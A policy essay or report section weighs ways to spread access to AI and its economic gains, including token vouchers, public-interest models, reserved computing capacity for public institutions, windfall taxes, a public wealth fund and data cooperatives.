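Anyone who proposes paying to spread access to AI needs to explain why it differs from other useful things that some people can't afford. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that people have a claim to what AI systems produce because developers trained them largely on knowledge that the public produced. They draw an analogy with copyrights and patents, which expire because knowledge eventually belongs to everyone, and with public libraries, which exist so that people can use that knowledge whatever they earn.

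The "intergenerational" part refers to energy. Crowcroft and colleagues expect demand to exceed electricity and network capacity, and companies then to ration access by price, region or institution. They want a right that protects people from unfair rationing today without using up resources that later generations will need. Existing law doesn't provide this right. The EU AI Act, for instance, places duties on companies but gives citizens no right of access.

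Their estimate of demand is doubtful. They imagine 1.47 billion smartphone users whose apps each send 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion a second in all. Few apps have a use for anywhere near 60 requests a second. But developers already lack the chips to serve everyone, so the argument about rationing doesn't depend on the estimate.

A library lends everyone the same books but doesn't supply a team of researchers. By analogy, a right to use a competent public model for health, legal and school questions seems defensible, but a right to use frontier models, or to get help writing exploits, does not follow. Any such right would also require someone to provide the service and pay for it.

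### Vouchers for AI use

Frazier wants Congress to create an AI Access Fund that would give every American a monthly allowance of tokens, which he calls the Token Floor. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified providers, and people could spend their allowance with any of them. The money would come from either a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers or the Universal Service Fund, which already supports access to broadband.

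Letting people choose their provider is the best part of the design. Altman once suggested giving every citizen a monthly share of a future OpenAI model's compute, which he called "Universal Basic Compute". Frazier objects that this would put one company in control of a basic service. Under Frazier's plan, a provider that served Maria badly would lose her as a customer.

A cheaper version could start with people on low incomes. Giving $10 a month to 40 million Americans would cost $4.8 billion a year before administrative costs. A 5% charge would cover that if the developers subject to it had $96 billion in combined annual revenue. Those developers would pass some of the charge on to paying customers such as the payment company.

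At Sol's prices, a short question with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs 2 cents, so a $10 voucher buys 500 of them. That is plenty for a person who wants help with a letter from an insurer, but $10 covers less than half of the $25 agent job in the table. The voucher would therefore narrow the gap between people who have a good chatbot and people who have none, but it would barely change the gap between Maria and a company with a thousand agents.

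Many people would also need help to use a token allowance. CircleID cites official figures that 21% of American adults are functionally illiterate, and they would find a text-based tool hard to use. *We Have the Tools to Head Off the Newest Digital Divide* (Dine, 2026) proposes letting states spend leftover federal broadband money on affordability and digital skills. That money would be a better source of funding than the Universal Service Fund, because taking money from broadband subsidies to pay for tokens could leave some people with an allowance but no internet connection.

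Vouchers add little danger, since people can spend them only on models that are already on sale with safeguards. But they don't help firms that lack approval to use a restricted model, and a national scheme doesn't help people in other countries, including poorer ones.

### Public computing and public-interest models

Electricity offers a precedent for public investment. By 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had power, compared with about 10% of farms, because private utilities saw no profit in running lines to scattered customers. Federal loans under the New Deal eventually brought power to the farms. Connected farms got the same electricity as cities, but AI is harder to equalise, because a public service could give everyone access and still offer a much weaker model than the one a bank buys.

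It could still be very useful for particular jobs. Sharp and colleagues suggest public-good agents that fill in forms and look for benefits a person is entitled to. A government could run one on an open-weight model, train it on the government's own rules and offer it free by phone and text. Taxpayers would pay for the agent and for the additional benefits as more people claimed what they were already entitled to. Some governments will see the cost of those additional benefits as a reason not to build it.

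Such an agent would help people with little money or education deal with the state, and a modest model may be good enough. It would also hold a lot of information about them, so without safeguards the people who rely on it most would be the easiest to watch. An independent public body should run it, keep conversations from the police and tax authorities unless a court orders otherwise, and let people export their records to another provider.

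Public computing for researchers would address the second kind of tokenocracy. A national science agency could buy time on commercial chips, and reviewers with no ties to AI developers could award it to researchers who test the companies' claims. This need not cost much, since at the prices AISI gave, running a thousand of its simulated network attacks with the open model GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000. Such a program would be narrower than the research commons Konwinski proposes and easier to start. Researchers would still be unable to test an internal-only model unless the developer or the law gave them access.

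### Guaranteed capacity for schools, courts and clinics

Subsidies for AI access don't help much when computing capacity is short. According to Frazier, developers with extra tokens to sell serve Fortune 500 companies first. If every legal aid office received a voucher during a chip shortage, the offices would compete with those companies for the same capacity, and prices might rise for everyone.

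Governments could ask for computing capacity instead. A developer that wants federal contracts could agree to set aside 2% of the computing power it uses for customers and sell it at cost to public schools, legal aid offices and community clinics. Each day, the developer would return any unused capacity to the market. It would lose some sales, and its other customers would wait slightly longer. The proposal covers models on general release, unlike the places reserved for hospitals in vetted cyber programmes.

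Legal aid shows the possible benefit. Frazier cites research in which having a representative cut the likelihood of deportation by 35 percentage points, and a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. Neither result shows that a chatbot wins cases, but an overworked lawyer who handles twice as many cases with AI could represent people who would otherwise have no lawyer.

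Courts could go further in simple disputes by offering landlord and tenant the same tool, with separate private accounts. The landlord could still buy something better, but the difference between them would be smaller. Schools' main shortage is probably of teachers who know how to use AI well, so part of any saving should pay for teacher training.

Guaranteed capacity reaches people through institutions they already use, so it is a good way to help those who would never apply for a voucher. But it leaves out small businesses and doesn't change who owns the developers.

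### Sharing the profits

Access to AI models can't fix the inequality between people who live on wages and people who own shares. Anthropic's scenarios, as reported by Business Today, allow a rough estimate of how large that inequality could become. In the study's "substantial" scenario, American output in 2030 is $36.3 trillion, about 8% higher than without AI, which implies $33.6 trillion without it. In the "extreme" scenario, output is $44.4 trillion and labour's share falls from around 60% to 45.2%.

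| | Output | Paid to labour | Paid to owners of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, at a 60% labour share | $33.6 trillion | $20.2 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
| Extreme scenario | $44.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

In an extreme scenario that may never happen, the economy grows by a third, but the whole gain of roughly $11 trillion a year goes to owners and workers as a group get nothing. If that happened, cheaper tokens would not be enough to spread the gains.

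A windfall tax would take part of profits above a normal return. Congress could, for example, charge large companies an extra 10% on profits above a 15% return on invested capital. If the tax applied to the full $11 trillion in the extreme scenario, it would raise about $1.1 trillion a year, or around $3,200 for each of some 340 million Americans. The real tax base would be smaller, because some of that income would go to ordinary investors or to companies with modest returns.

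The tax should apply to every large company, not only AI developers, because competition may push the developers' profits down and leave the windfall with chip makers, cloud companies or the banks that use AI best. Companies would still try to book their profits abroad. And if investors expected a very high tax, they would hold back some of the investment that creates the windfall.

Unlike a voucher, this tax also applies when a developer keeps its best model for itself. If the developer sells payment software built with an internal-only model and drives the payment company out of business, the tax recovers some of the gain for the public, but it doesn't restore the payment company.

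A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies instead of taxing their profits, much as Alaska's fund invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Frontier developers could contribute 2% of their shares, perhaps in return for long-term access to public land and electricity. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion in late November, so 2% of its shares would be worth about $26 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, each American would get about $3. This tiny sum would grow only if the companies became vastly more valuable. The fund is best understood as insurance, which is much cheaper to arrange before the gains arrive than afterwards.

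It also carries a political risk, because a government that owns part of Anthropic earns more when its officials treat the company leniently. Non-voting shares and an independent manager would reduce this conflict. Spreading the fund's holdings across the whole economy would reduce it further, but the fund would then gain less if AI companies captured most of the profit.

Neither measure helps people abroad unless American voters choose to share the money. Nigeria can tax what a developer sells there, but so few Nigerians buy it that the tax would raise little. As an alternative that crosses borders, *The token economy requires collective data governance* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) calls for cooperatives of internet users and creators to negotiate with AI developers over their data. The cooperatives would work like the societies that collect royalties for musicians, and members would share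 the proceeds.

The payments would be small for most people. If developers paid $1 billion a year and a billion users shared it equally, each would receive a dollar. A cooperative of Indonesian journalists or Kenyan translators might earn its members more, because it could withhold work that developers need. Members would also jointly set the terms on which companies may use their work, which gives them a say in AI development that neither a dividend nor a voucher provides. But developers have already trained on much of the existing material, so the cooperatives' bargaining power depends mainly on their members' future work.
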